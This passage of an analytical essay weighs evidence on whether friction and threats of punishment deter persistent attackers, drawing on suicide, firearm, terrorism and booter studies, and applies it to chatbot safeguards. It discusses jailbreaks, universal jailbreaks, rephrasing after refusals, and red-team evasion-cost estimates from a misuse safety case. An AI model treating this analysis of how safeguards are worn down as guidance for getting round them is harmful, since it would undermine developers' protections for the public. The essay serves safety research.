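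Felson and Clarke suggest that every alternative had some drawback that gas did not, which kept more people from switching. Some alternatives took preparation or more courage, and others needed equipment that few people owned. Or the crisis may have passed before the person found another way. The annual figures fit both explanations, but the difference matters for safeguards. An obstacle can protect people for good if they reject the alternatives, but if the crisis passes, the obstacle only has to last as long as the crisis does.

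### The Golden Gate Bridge

To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to follow individuals. Richard Seiden's 1978 study *Where Are They Now?* followed 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Most did not go elsewhere and keep trying until they killed themselves, though they had years in which they could have.

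The study is limited evidence about physical barriers. People who were restrained may have been more hesitant than those who jumped before anyone could reach them. A fence only gives a person time, whereas the 515 people were stopped by someone who could talk to them, and some may have received treatment afterwards.

Workers finished installing safety nets at the Golden Gate Bridge in January 2024, so researchers can now study the effect of a physical barrier there directly. BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers to prevent suicides by jumping* summarises research that found an average of 2.48 suicides a month at the bridge from January 2000 to July 2018, 1.83 during the installation, and 0.67 in 2024, a fall of 73% from the first period to the last. According to KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in*, eight people died there in 2024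 and four in 2025, with none in the second half of 2025.

People in despair kept coming to the bridge. Staff, volunteers and others intervened 8.22 times a month before the installation, 14.42 times a month during the work and 11 times a month in 2024. The researchers think the later drop may mean that fewer people were coming to jump. It is hard to conclude much from these figures, because the number of interventions also depends on how many people are watching.

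The researchers could not check whether people had died at other sites or by other methods, and they had only one year of data after the nets were complete. Seiden's follow-up makes it less likely that people switched in large numbers, but it covers a different group from decades earlier. Of the three, the gas figures are still the best evidence on total deaths because they cover every method in the country.

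### Waiting for a handgun

A waiting period is a purer test of delay, because the buyer can still get the gun at the same price but has to wait for it. State waiting periods in the United States run from three to 14 days, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The wait is meant to give anger or despair time to fade, although the police can also use it to look into the buyer.

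*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) uses every change in state waiting-period laws since 1970 to compare gun deaths with and without a wait. It estimates that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%. States that choose to pass such a law may differ from those that don't, so the paper also examines a 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a wait on some states at a time they had not chosen. The results again pointed to fewer homicides.

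*Achieving health equity in US suicides* quotes an estimate that waiting periods for buying a gun reduce gun suicides by 7–11%. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, a statistical paper that uses Wisconsin's 2015 repeal of its 48-hour waiting period as an example, cites a literature review that found "moderate evidence" that they reduce gun suicides.

The 17% figure for homicide is much less secure. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates the effect of waiting periods on gun homicide from the fifth year after the laws came into force. It gives a ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no change, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.14. A 17% reduction would be a ratio of 0.83, which lies outside that interval, so the newer result conflicts with the older one and isn't just too imprecise to show an effect.

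The disagreement over suicide is milder. The ratio for gun suicide is 0.98, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.06, which is consistent with a 7% reduction but not an 11% one. *Trends and Disparities* reaches a similar overall view, that waiting periods may reduce gun suicides but that the evidence on homicides is limited.

A smaller effect on homicide would make sense, because someone who already owns a gun doesn't have to wait, and a quarrel can start again next week. A short delay probably prevents some suicides but may or may not prevent homicides, so the case for AI safeguards shouldn't rest on the 17% figure alone.

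Whether a delay stops someone also depends on how long they have been planning. *Trends and Disparities* reports that waiting periods of two to seven days appeared most effective at reducing gun deaths. A wait that long outlasts most rages, but it would not hinder someone who has set a date three months ahead. A two-day wait for ChatGPT's answers would still have left Livelsberger three days to act on them.

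### Planned attacks

Mass shootings are closer to what worries AI developers, because the attackers often plan and many expect to die or go to prison. For *Situational Crime Prevention as a Harm Mitigation Policy for Active Shooter Incidents* (2024), Greene-Colozzi and Freilich used public sources to build a data set on 555 sites of active shootings and mass public shootings, and examined whether the situational measures at each site were related to the number of casualties.

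Sites with stronger "holistic" prevention, a combination of measures that work together, had fewer casualties. Greene-Colozzi and Freilich also took the attackers' motivation into account, because critics often say that a determined person will find a way round any obstacle. The measures were still associated with less harm when the attacker was highly motivated. Even an attacker who will accept any personal loss has limited time before the police arrive, and getting past a locked door takes some of that time.

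But all 555 sites were attacked, so the data leave out buildings where good security led someone to give up or choose another building. The study can therefore show that the measures limit harm, but not how many attacks they prevent. Well-protected sites may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as size or distance from a police station, and those differences may explain some of the reduction in harm.

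Freilich, Chermak and Klein (2019), in *Investigating the Applicability of Situational Crime Prevention*, argued earlier that such measures could stop mass attacks as well as make them less deadly. They supported this with examples and proposed ways to test it. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the 555 sites do not test it.

Individual measures can also work less well than expected. In *Mitigating the Harm of Public Mass Shooting Incidents Through Situational Crime Prevention*, Greene-Colozzi (2022) studied US shootings between 1966 and 2019 and found that protective building design had contradictory effects that depended on how the attacker and the victims behaved during the shooting. In eight cases she examined closely, prevention often failed because people did not carry out procedures that were already in place, a problem that adding another procedure would not have fixed.

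### Passing states and settled plans

Obstacles appear to prevent an act when the wish to do it is temporary or when the person will accept only one method. For planned attacks, there is better evidence that obstacles limit the harm than that they prevent the attack, because researchers have measured casualties at attacked sites but have no good count of the attacks that never happened.

This distinction does not match the one between expressive and instrumental crime. Suicide has almost nothing to do with profit, yet changing the gas supply greatly reduced it. The distinction also does not depend only on how strong the motive is. The people who used gas were desperate enough to die, but after the change, most of those whom gas would have killed do not seem to have died another way.

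None of these studies examines ideological attackers separately, who may have many methods to choose from and comrades to keep them committed. There is little evidence about excitement beyond Hayward's examples and the interviews with people who attack language models for fun. A reasonable guess is that dull, inconspicuous obstacles deter thrill-seekers more than impressive ones do, but nobody in this debate has tested it.

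### What changes with a chatbot

None of this research concerns AI, so its relevance to chatbots is debatable. The biggest difference is how easily someone can try again. A gun buyer has to wait days and a person at the bridge would have to travel somewhere else, but a user refused by a chatbot can rephrase the question in ten seconds.

A simple model shows why this matters more for some users than for others. Let s be the chance that any one attempt gets the prohibited answer, and q the chance that the user gives up after a refusal. The user either succeeds at once, with probability s, or is refused and carries on, with probability (1 − s)(1 − q), in which case they are back where they started. The chance P that they eventually succeed therefore satisfies

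P = s + (1 − s)(1 − q)P

which gives

P = s / (s + q − sq)

Suppose that 5% of attempts to get past a safeguard succeed. A user with a 50% chance of giving up after each refusal eventually gets the answer about 10% of the time. A user with a 1% chance of giving up gets it about 84% of the time. The safeguard refuses both users at the same rate, and almost all of the difference comes from persistence.

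The numbers are invented, and the model is too pessimistic about safeguards in some ways. If a chatbot refuses one version of a question, it is more likely to refuse the next, so the attempts are not independent. The provider may also notice the repeated attempts and close the account. Still, the model illustrates how a refusal can work well on people in a passing state and badly on those with a settled plan.

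A refusal is also too short to be a cooling-off period. A provider could create one by suspending an account for, say, three days after a request for help with violence. But the suspension would cover only that company's service, whereas a state's waiting period covers every licensed dealer in the state. The change in the gas supply was more complete still, because no household could keep the old gas. Someone with an open-weight model on their own computer could keep using it even if every provider suspended their account.

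A chatbot also usually provides information about a method rather than the method itself. Detoxified gas could no longer kill, but refusing to explain a weapon leaves it just as dangerous. The explanation is still available elsewhere, at least to a user with the training to find and follow it.

The comparison with gas works better when the model's output is itself the harm. Someone who has just gone through a break-up might angrily ask an image generator for a fake sexual picture of their former partner. They may be ashamed of this the next day, and they may not have the skill to make the picture by hand. A refusal removes an easy method while they want to use it, much as the new gas did. Refusals probably prevent more expressive harm in cases like this than in any other kind, although bombs receive more attention.

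When an attack needs weeks of help from a chatbot, anger has more time to fade, but the people who keep asking tend to be those whose anger lasts. By the fourth week, most of the people likeliest to give up after a refusal have already left, so a safeguard that works well on the first day may do much less against those who remain.

For those people, the shooting research suggests the more modest aim of making their attacks less deadly. A would-be bomber who can't get reliable instructions may turn to a knife or fireworks, and fewer people may die. But the measures at the shooting sites slowed the attacker during the attack, while a chatbot's safeguards act beforehand and somewhere else. Those safeguards reduce casualties only if the advice they withhold would have made the attack deadlier.

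## Does the threat of punishment deter them?

An AI provider can threaten users as well as obstruct them, by warning that it will close their accounts, report them to the police or tell other people what they asked for. A threat doesn't make an attack harder to carry out. It deters only users who expect bad consequences and care about them, so at first glance threats seem to be the safeguard least suited to a cost-insensitive attacker.

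### Certainty and severity

Among ordinary offenders, a high chance of getting caught deters more than a harsh sentence does. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), published by the US Department of Justice's National Institute of Justice, summarises a 2013 essay in which the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence. Even very harsh punishment does little to deter offenders who see only a slim chance of getting caught, and police deter crime when they make capture seem more likely. Nagin later narrowed the claim in *Deterrence* to the certainty of apprehension, meaning the chance of getting caught at all.

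*An Experimental Investigation of Deterrence* reports the same result from a small experiment, in which 256 people who had signed up for a survey could earn extra money by cheating on a quiz. Fewer of them cheated when detection was more certain, but not when the penalty was heavier. People who cared more about the present than the future were more likely to cheat.

Becker's model accounts for this only if offenders prefer risk, but timing may also be part of the explanation. Nagin and Pogarsky (2004), in *Time and Punishment*, point out that offenders tend to get the money or the thrill immediately, while the punishment comes much later, and the extra years of a longer sentence later still.

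Suppose a man cares half as much about each year of his life as about the year before it. If the first year of a prison sentence counts as 1, the second counts as 0.5 and the third as 0.25. Five years then add up to 1.94 and ten years to 2.00. Doubling his sentence from five years to ten makes it only about 3% worse in his eyes, whereas doubling his chance of getting caught doubles the penalty he expects. If slow courts delay the start of the sentence by a year, all these figures halve, and so does the added deterrence from catching more people.

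Nagin and Pogarsky distinguish this kind of discounting from impulsivity. Someone who discounts has thought about prison and doesn't much mind it, while an impulsive person hasn't thought about it. An on-screen warning could remind an impulsive person of a consequence they do care about, but it tells someone who discounts nothing new. *Impulsivity or Discounting* (2022) considers another reason for discounting, which is that people who expect to die young have little reason to fear being in prison later in life.

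### Dying and being known

An attacker who expects to die in the attack is the extreme case of insensitivity to punishment. In *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) use suicide attacks to show how little a penalty can matter compared with what the attacker expects to achieve. They argue that terrorists in general worry less about their own punishment than other criminals do, because the rewards they expect are progress for their movement and status for themselves. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, adds that people close to dead or imprisoned terrorists often celebrate them as heroes, which very few other prisoners can expect.

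For people who want to be known, a higher chance of identification can even make an attack more attractive. Let V be the value of the attack itself, p the chance that the police identify the attacker, f the punishment, and a the value the attacker places on being known for it. The expected value of the attack is then

V + p(a − f)

Raising p makes burglary less attractive because a is zero or negative for a burglar. But if an attacker values notoriety more than they fear prison, a is larger than f, so raising p makes the attack more attractive. Such an attacker may raise p deliberately, for example by publishing a manifesto under their own name.

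An attacker who is caught before the attack, however, loses V, the thing they care about most, whether or not they fear prison. A would-be martyr may therefore ignore the threat of a life sentence but worry a good deal about police stopping them before they can act.

### British measures in Northern Ireland

Governments have threatened and punished ideological attackers for decades, so researchers can study what followed. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) uses data on attacks from 1969 to 1992 to examine six prominent measures against republican groups such as the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The results below come from the summary in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Laura Dugan*, and the description of the curfew comes from Dugan and Chenoweth.

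| Measure | What the British government did | Risk of new attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internment | Detained nearly 2,000 suspects | Rose |
| Criminalisation and "Ulsterisation" | Treated jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals and made the local police responsible for security | Rose |
| Gibraltar shootings | Shot and killed three IRA members | Rose |
| Operation Motorman | Sent in a surge of more than 30,000 troops | Fell |
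| Two others, including a 36-hour curfew | Searched homes for weapons and signs of IRA membership (during the curfew) | No clear change |

LaFree and colleagues used a hazard model, which estimates the risk of another attack from the time between one attack and the next. In its basic form, the model is

h = h₀ × exp(βG + γC)

where h is the risk of a new attack, h₀ the baseline risk, G is 1 while a measure is in force and 0 otherwise, and C stands for other influences. If exp(β) is 1.25, attacks were 25% more likely at any given moment while the measure applied. LaFree and colleagues read a significant fall in the risk as deterrence and a significant rise as backlash, in which punishment provokes more violence. If the risk doesn't change, either the measure did nothing or the two effects cancelled out.

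It is hard to be sure that the measures caused the changes, because governments tend to get tough when violence is already rising, and we cannot observe what would have happened in Northern Ireland without internment. The model can adjust for how close together the latest attacks were, but not for everything ministers knew when they acted. *Is Counter Terrorism Counterproductive*, a study of 3,328 attacks by Northern Irish groups, found that at least one group became more active after five of six government interventions. It covers the same years, so it is not really independent confirmation.

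Operation Motorman may not have worked by deterrence either. With 30,000 extra soldiers present, a bomber is more likely to be caught before reaching the target and may be unable to reach it. That would be denial, even though the model counts any fall in attacks as deterrence.

A similar study of the Basque separatist group ETA, *Examining Deterrence and Backlash effects in counterterrorism* (2015), found that the risk of attacks rose by an estimated 8% to 49% in the three years after France started deporting and extraditing ETA members. ETA's response included about 50 attacks on French interests in Spain. Spanish officials were also running an illegal death squad at the time, and the model could not separate its effect from that of the extraditions. Yet experts credit French cooperation with much of ETA's long decline. A measure can provoke revenge in the first few years and still weaken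 a group in the long run, if only because imprisoned members are much less able to carry out attacks.

Dugan and Chenoweth similarly found that, from 1987 to 2004, Israel's repressive actions towards Palestinians never led to fewer terrorist attacks and sometimes led to more, while its conciliatory actions were generally followed by fewer. They took their data on government actions from media reports, but Alimi and Maney argue in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence* that declassified security files are more accurate because officials try to hide repression.

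Even some people who are willing to die can be deterred, evidently because they still care what happens to their families. Dugan and Chenoweth cite a study in which demolishing the family homes of suicide attackers reduced later suicide attacks, although demolishing other Palestinian homes as a precaution sharply increased them. An AI company couldn't threaten attackers' families and shouldn't want to.

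In an evidence review, START concludes that harsh legal measures against violent extremists are more likely to cause backlash than deterrence, but it notes that most of the research covers single countries, usually democracies. The research also mostly concerns organised groups. Internment could turn a whole community against the government and bring the IRA new recruits, but a lone user who loses a chatbot account usually has no such community behind them, and the loss is far milder than prison. These studies are good evidence that severe punishment often fails to deter committed groups, but much weaker evidence that an account ban would provoke an attack.

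### Sacred values

Some believers may not weigh costs and benefits at all. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises in the study. Some also held a "sacred value", meaning one they would not trade for peace however much their people gained. Keeping land was a sacred value for 46% of the settlers, and the right of return to their former homes in Israel was one for about four in five refugees.

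The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with the students, the basic version created two states but required Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. In the second version, Israel would also pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. In the third, instead of paying, Israel would formally give up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

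Offering money reduced anger about the deal and support for violence against it among participants who disliked the compromise but did not hold the issue sacred. The same offer increased both among participants who did hold it sacred.

A symbolic concession from the other side had the opposite effect on these believers, cutting the odds of intense support for a violent response by three-quarters among the settlers and roughly halving the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students. The concession did not seem to make them more confident that the deal would work, so they were probably responding to the gesture itself.

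Ginges and colleagues suggest that raising the costs of an action can backfire in the same way as raising the benefits of a compromise. They may be right, but they tested offers, not threats. A payment may offend people because it puts a price on something sacred. A threat of prison doesn't, and it could produce fear, defiance or no reaction. The study also measured how people felt about imaginary deals, and very few of the participants will ever attack anyone.

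Still, the results suggest that some believers won't be deterred by any penalty, however large. They don't imply that believers ignore penalties in everything they do. A man may regard his cause as sacred without feeling that way about his ChatGPT account. The threat of losing the account doesn't require him to compromise on the cause, so he will probably treat it as a practical problem.

### Denial-of-service attacks for sale

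Threats have worked better on people who break the rules out of boredom, curiosity or rivalry. Some of the best evidence concerns "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. The people who run booters can make a lot of money, but profit is unlikely to be their customers' usual motive. Most attacks hit gaming websites or home users, who are probably playing online games, and attacks increase in the school holidays. This is an inference, because *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, did not ask customers why they paid.

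Collier and colleagues used decoy computers, which booters tried to exploit, to count attacks. They modelled the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the season and the rising trend, and found five periods when attacks fell well below the expected level. Each period came at about the same time as an action against booters or the people behind large attacks.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
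| --- | --- | --- |
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a 19-year-old over the vDOS booter (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the biggest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, among other events (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
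| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers looked for the falls first and then for events that could explain them, which makes a chance match more likely than if they had picked the events in advance. Court cases had no consistent effect. In April 2017, a British court sentenced another 19-year-old to two years for running a booter, and no significant fall followed. The longest-lasting falls came after the forum closure and the FBI operation. Both added friction by making working booters harder to find, so these two results are weak evidence about fear of punishment.

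The British advertisements are a better test of a threat, because they did not shut down any booters. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google ads warning young people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal.

Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign. Collier and colleagues compared British and American attack counts, setting both to 100 in June 2016. The slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on British targets started growing again a few months after the campaign ended. Attackers probably tend to live in the same country as their victims, so the most likely explanation is that fewer British people started using booters.

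This was one campaign in one country, and the agency did not choose at random who saw the warning. The vDOS sentencing came just before the campaign started, although the fall in attacks after the sentencing lasted only three weeks. The exact slopes deserve little weight, but the contrast with the United States is large and lasted for months.

Collier and colleagues doubt that the advertisements worked by making people recalculate their risks. Booter users commonly tell each other that the attacks do little harm and are more or less legal, and the advertisements contradicted this before newcomers believed it. In Cornish and Clarke's terms, they removed an excuse. If that is right, the same warning would do little to deter someone who already knows that bombing is a crime.

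Enforcement also provoked some of these attackers. After Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks while they fell in most of the other countries studied. Collier and colleagues presume this was revenge.

Police have since gone after many more booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied takedowns in December 2022 and May 2023, in which police seized around 60 web addresses. FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025) reports that booters recovered fast but the disruption was lasting.

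### A warning to intruders

The British advertisements reached people before they had done anything. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), David Maimon and his co-authors tested a warning on people who had already broken into a computer. They set up 86 computers for intruders to attack in one experiment, which recorded 1,058 intrusions, and 502 in another, which recorded 3,768. Only some of the computers displayed a warning banner once an intruder got in.

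The banner did not make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions, but it did make intrusions shorter. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, which means that offenders limit their offending to reduce their risk but don't stop. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*, the effect was weaker when intruders repeatedly attacked high-bandwidth computers over a long time. These computers were probably more useful to intruders, so the banner may have had less effect on people who had more to gain.

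In a follow-up, *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015) tested a message about surveillance. Intruders who had seen it were less likely to type commands during longer first visits. Wilson and colleagues call this modest support for restrictive deterrence.

This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the booter study because it compares computers with and without a banner. But the researchers couldn't see the intruders' motives, and some may have been automated programs that can't read a warning. Shorter visits also help only if harm builds up over time. They would limit someone who needs weeks of coaching from a chatbot, but not someone who gets the one answer they need in the first five minutes.

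### What an AI provider can threaten

None of these people were responding to a threat from an AI company, so the table below is a judgement about what such threats would probably do.

| Motive | Losing the account | Prosecution | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity or excitement | Deters some people, and a few take it as a challenge | Deters newcomers who had thought the act was legal | Deters people with a job or reputation to lose, but rewards those who want credit |
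| Anger | Does little while the anger lasts | Helps only if the reminder makes the person stop and think | May humiliate the person and make the anger worse |
| Ideology or deep grievance | Is mostly a practical nuisance | Does little | Matters before the attack, when it could end the plan |
| A wish to die or to be notorious | Does little | Does nothing to a person who expects to die | May be part of the reward afterwards, but could end the plan beforehand |

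Nagin's work suggests that a provider trying to deter people who attack out of curiosity should focus on making detection seem likely, not on making the penalty sound frightening. A user who thinks nobody reads the chats has no reason to fear a lifetime ban more than a one-week suspension. The threat also has to be true. Getting a chatbot to write something forbidden may break the provider's terms without breaking any law, and hobbyists who share their experiences will soon learn if the provider is bluffing about going to the police.

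A threat is most likely to provoke someone when it seems unfair or humiliating, or gives them an obvious enemy. Dugan and Chenoweth cite research suggesting that people may become defiant when punishment makes the authority look illegitimate. A novelist who gets a police warning for asking about poisons would have reason to be angry, although they are unlikely to poison anyone. The same message could confirm an already aggrieved user's belief that powerful institutions are against them. ETA's attacks on French businesses and the many attacks on the Netherlands also suggest that whoever makes the threat can become a target. An AI company should consider this before it publicizes the people it has caught.

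Threats that deter only curious users can still help against dangerous ones. The Niskanen Center's *Certainty as a foundation for justice* argues that deterring people with only a marginal incentive to offend leaves the courts more resources for serious and persistent offenders. Similarly, if 900 of 1,000 rule-breakers stop after a credible warning, an AI provider's reviewers can spend ten times as long on each of the remaining 100. This works only if the dangerous users remain visible to reviewers, and the threat gives them a reason to hide.

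## How much protection does added effort give?

Unlike a threat, friction (any added effort, delay or inconvenience between a user and a harmful result) takes up an attacker's time even if they are not afraid. But a developer who knows that testers needed 100 hours to get past a model's safeguards still doesn't know how many attacks that much effort would prevent.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to estimate harm from the hours of effort that safeguards demand of attackers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute, where some of the co-authors work, presents the method in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one way, though not the only one, to use test results in decisions about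 release.

The attacker in this safety case is a "novice", a lone actor with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. An "attempt" counts only after the novice has spent more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Boko Haram's AI units would not count as novices, and most stabbings would not count as attempts.

### Measuring the evasion cost

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of an attack. The developer then pays a red team to attack its safeguards and try to get useful answers to these requests. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. An evasion-cost curve plots the number of requests each tester gets fulfilled against the hours they spend.

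Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer lets testers keep their accounts. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, based on a separate test of how long banned users take to regain access.

Clymer and colleagues try to be cautious by using testers who are more skilled than novices, earn bonuses for success and can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. But far more people will attack a released model than any red team can include, so the developer has to keep testing after release.

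One of those people may find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer most prohibited requests in a field. The first answer might then take 80 hours and the next 99 almost no time. If a hobbyist publishes the technique, a novice needs only enough time to find and copy it.

Clymer and colleagues propose fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month. In their simulation, which used illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed a long time to finish their attempts. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

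### The equations

The next step is to turn the evasion cost into an estimate of harm, which requires several other quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| T, with density f(t) | Time a person invests in an attempt (the willingness-to-pay distribution) | Experts on the threat |
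| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| Q | Hazardous requests a person makes per unit of time to an assistant without safeguards | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| E(r) | Total time a person needs to evade the safeguards for r requests | The red team |
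| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the safeguarded assistant | Calculated from the three rows above |

Each of the three p functions is a time-cost curve, which relates the time invested to the chance of success. The yearly risk in any of the three situations is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

with the integral running from zero to infinity. It takes every length of time a person might invest, multiplies the chance that they invest it by the chance that it is enough, and adds up the results. The harm that the safeguarded assistant adds, its "uplift", is R_post − R_none.

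To get p_post, Clymer and colleagues shift the unsafeguarded curve to the right by the time spent on evasion:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a person makes three useful requests a day. Without safeguards, 60 requests take 20 days and give them a 4% chance of success. If evading the safeguards for those 60 requests takes another 30 days, they reach the same 4% chance after 50 days, so the safeguards delay the person without making the assistant less useful to them.

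The paper's equation 2, for the risk with no assistant, contains an error. It uses p_pre where the paper's own definitions require p_none. As printed, it would have the developer subtract the risk of an assistant with no safeguards at all. Because safeguards in this model can only slow people down, the uplift could then never be positive, and every model would pass. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the surrounding text describes the step correctly. The corrected uplift is

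U = aD ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

Even after this correction, p_post falls below p_none if evasion takes long enough, so releasing the assistant appears to make the world safer than having no assistant. This happens because novices in the model keep making the same requests however long each one takes. A real attacker would eventually switch from the assistant to other sources, such as textbooks, so p_post should never be lower than p_none.

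### Who is still willing after 200 hours?

The result depends heavily on f(t), especially its tail, the few people who would invest far more time than the rest. For example, if an attack takes exactly 100 hours with an unsafeguarded model and is impossible without a model, the integral reduces to the share of people willing to invest 100 hours. If safeguards add another 100 hours, it becomes the share willing to invest 200.

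The table covers 1,000 people who start planning this attack, under three assumptions about how many hours they are willing to spend. In the first, that number is exponentially distributed with a mean of 50 hours, so the share still going after t hours is e^(−t/50). In the second, it follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, so the share is m/t, where m is the minimum anyone is willing to spend (13.5 hours here). In the third, most people drop out early and the rest never give up.

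| Willingness to pay | Willing to invest 100 hours | 200 hours | 400 hours | Fall in successful attacks from adding 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 135 | 18 | Fewer than 1 | 86% |
| Pareto | 135 | 68 | 34 | 50% |
| Never give up | 135 | 135 | 135 | 0% |

All three groups have 135 people willing to put in 100 hours, so a developer who knew only that number could not tell whether the safeguards prevent most attacks or none. With an exponential distribution, every extra 100 hours removes 86% of the remaining attackers. With the Pareto distribution, the total effort has to double each time to halve the number of attackers, so cutting attacks by 86% from their level at 100 hours would take about 640 added hours instead of 100. This Pareto distribution also has an infinite mean, so asking experts how many hours the average attacker would spend would be useless.

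Real attackers are probably a mixture of people who give up as the required effort grows and people who never do. Suppose that 130 of the 135 follow the exponential pattern and five never give up. After 100 added hours, about 23 people remain, a fall of 83%. After 200, about seven remain, and beyond that almost everyone left is one of the five. A developer who saw the large early drop could wrongly conclude that adding more hours would stop the rest.

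*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of when to release open-weight models, supports the first half of this account. Sophisticated users can remove such a model's default safeguards, but the safeguards can still deter opportunistic users with little skill. They also slow down defensive users, such as people looking for security holes to fix. The safeguards are worthwhile only if the misuse they prevent outweighs the defensive work and other benefits lost. Adding hours of effort to deter the last five people would therefore not be worthwhile, because everyone else would face the added effort too.

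Attackers also differ in luck and skill, which an average doesn't show. Suppose evading the safeguards takes 100 hours on average, but half the attackers find a ready-made jailbreak at once and the other half need 200 hours. Even if willingness falls exponentially with the effort required, successful attacks drop by only 49%, because the safeguards don't delay the first half at all. Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a random quantity, so their method can allow for this, but a developer who puts only the average into the model will overstate the protection.

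### Exposure time

An attacker who never gives up can still be caught. Suppose each of the 100 added hours gives the provider a 1% chance of detecting and stopping the attacker. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the added hours stop about 63% of the people on whom friction alone had no effect. For the Pareto group, adding detection to friction raises the reduction from 50% to 82%.

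Added effort can prevent attacks even when the attacker doesn't care about it, because the extra time leaves the attacker exposed to detection for longer. This is a form of denial, since it doesn't depend on changing the attacker's mind. The same hours act as deterrence when an attacker gives up in frustration.

The 63% figure, however, assumes a 1% chance of detection each hour. At 0.1%, the added time stops fewer than 10% of attackers. The figure also assumes that the chances are independent from one hour to the next. If monitoring never detects half the attackers and the other half face a 2% chance each hour, the average is still 1%, but the added time stops only 43%. How accurately providers can detect attackers is therefore at least as important as how long safeguards delay them.

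Detection also has to come early enough to leave time for a response. Designers of security for guarded sites count a barrier as useful only if it delays the intruder longer than the guards need to respond after the first alarm. A wall that the intruder climbs before setting off any alarm adds no protection. Similarly, a provider that takes a week to review a flagged account will not stop someone who was three days from finishing.

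Terrorist plots give a rough idea of how much protection comes from attackers being exposed to detection outside the chatbot. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, identified 35 plots from September 2001 to June 2011, of which 28 ended in arrest and seven in an attempted or completed attack. The 30 plots whose start he could date approximately lasted an estimated 270 days on average, with 95% lasting between 33 and 750 days.

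If 80% of plots end in arrest after an average of 270 days, the chance of arrest is about 0.3% a day. At that rate, police would arrest only about 4% of plotters during 100 hours of extra work done full time, over 12 or 13 days. If the plotters could spare only an hour each evening, the work would take 100 days, and about 26% would be arrested. The police have more time to notice a slow attacker, while the provider sees the same 100 hours of chats at either pace.

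This calculation is crude because the chance of arrest is unlikely to be constant. In some cases, such as the plot against the Fort Dix army base, an informant was already with the plotters. *Jihadist Plots in the United States* (Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson, 2017) counted 109 plots from 1993 to early 2016, of which 72% were completely foiled and 13 succeeded. Plotting is clearly risky, but this count does not show that longer plots fail more often. Both counts also concern an ideology that American police were watching closely, and a lone person with a private grievance may attract less attention.

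Added effort can also stop an attacker by exhausting his resources. A man with $30,000 who spends $3,000 a month on rent and materials can keep going for ten months. One hundred extra hours of work would take him a little over half a month full-time and cost roughly $1,700, which he can afford. An extra year of work would stop him however determined he was. A safeguard that works this way has to use up most of an attacker's resources, which is usually far more than it takes to deter an opportunist.

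### More attempts, and more than time

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They acknowledge that some are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative. But the assumption that the number of attempts each year is fixed is hard to make conservative without knowing how many more people AI might encourage to try.

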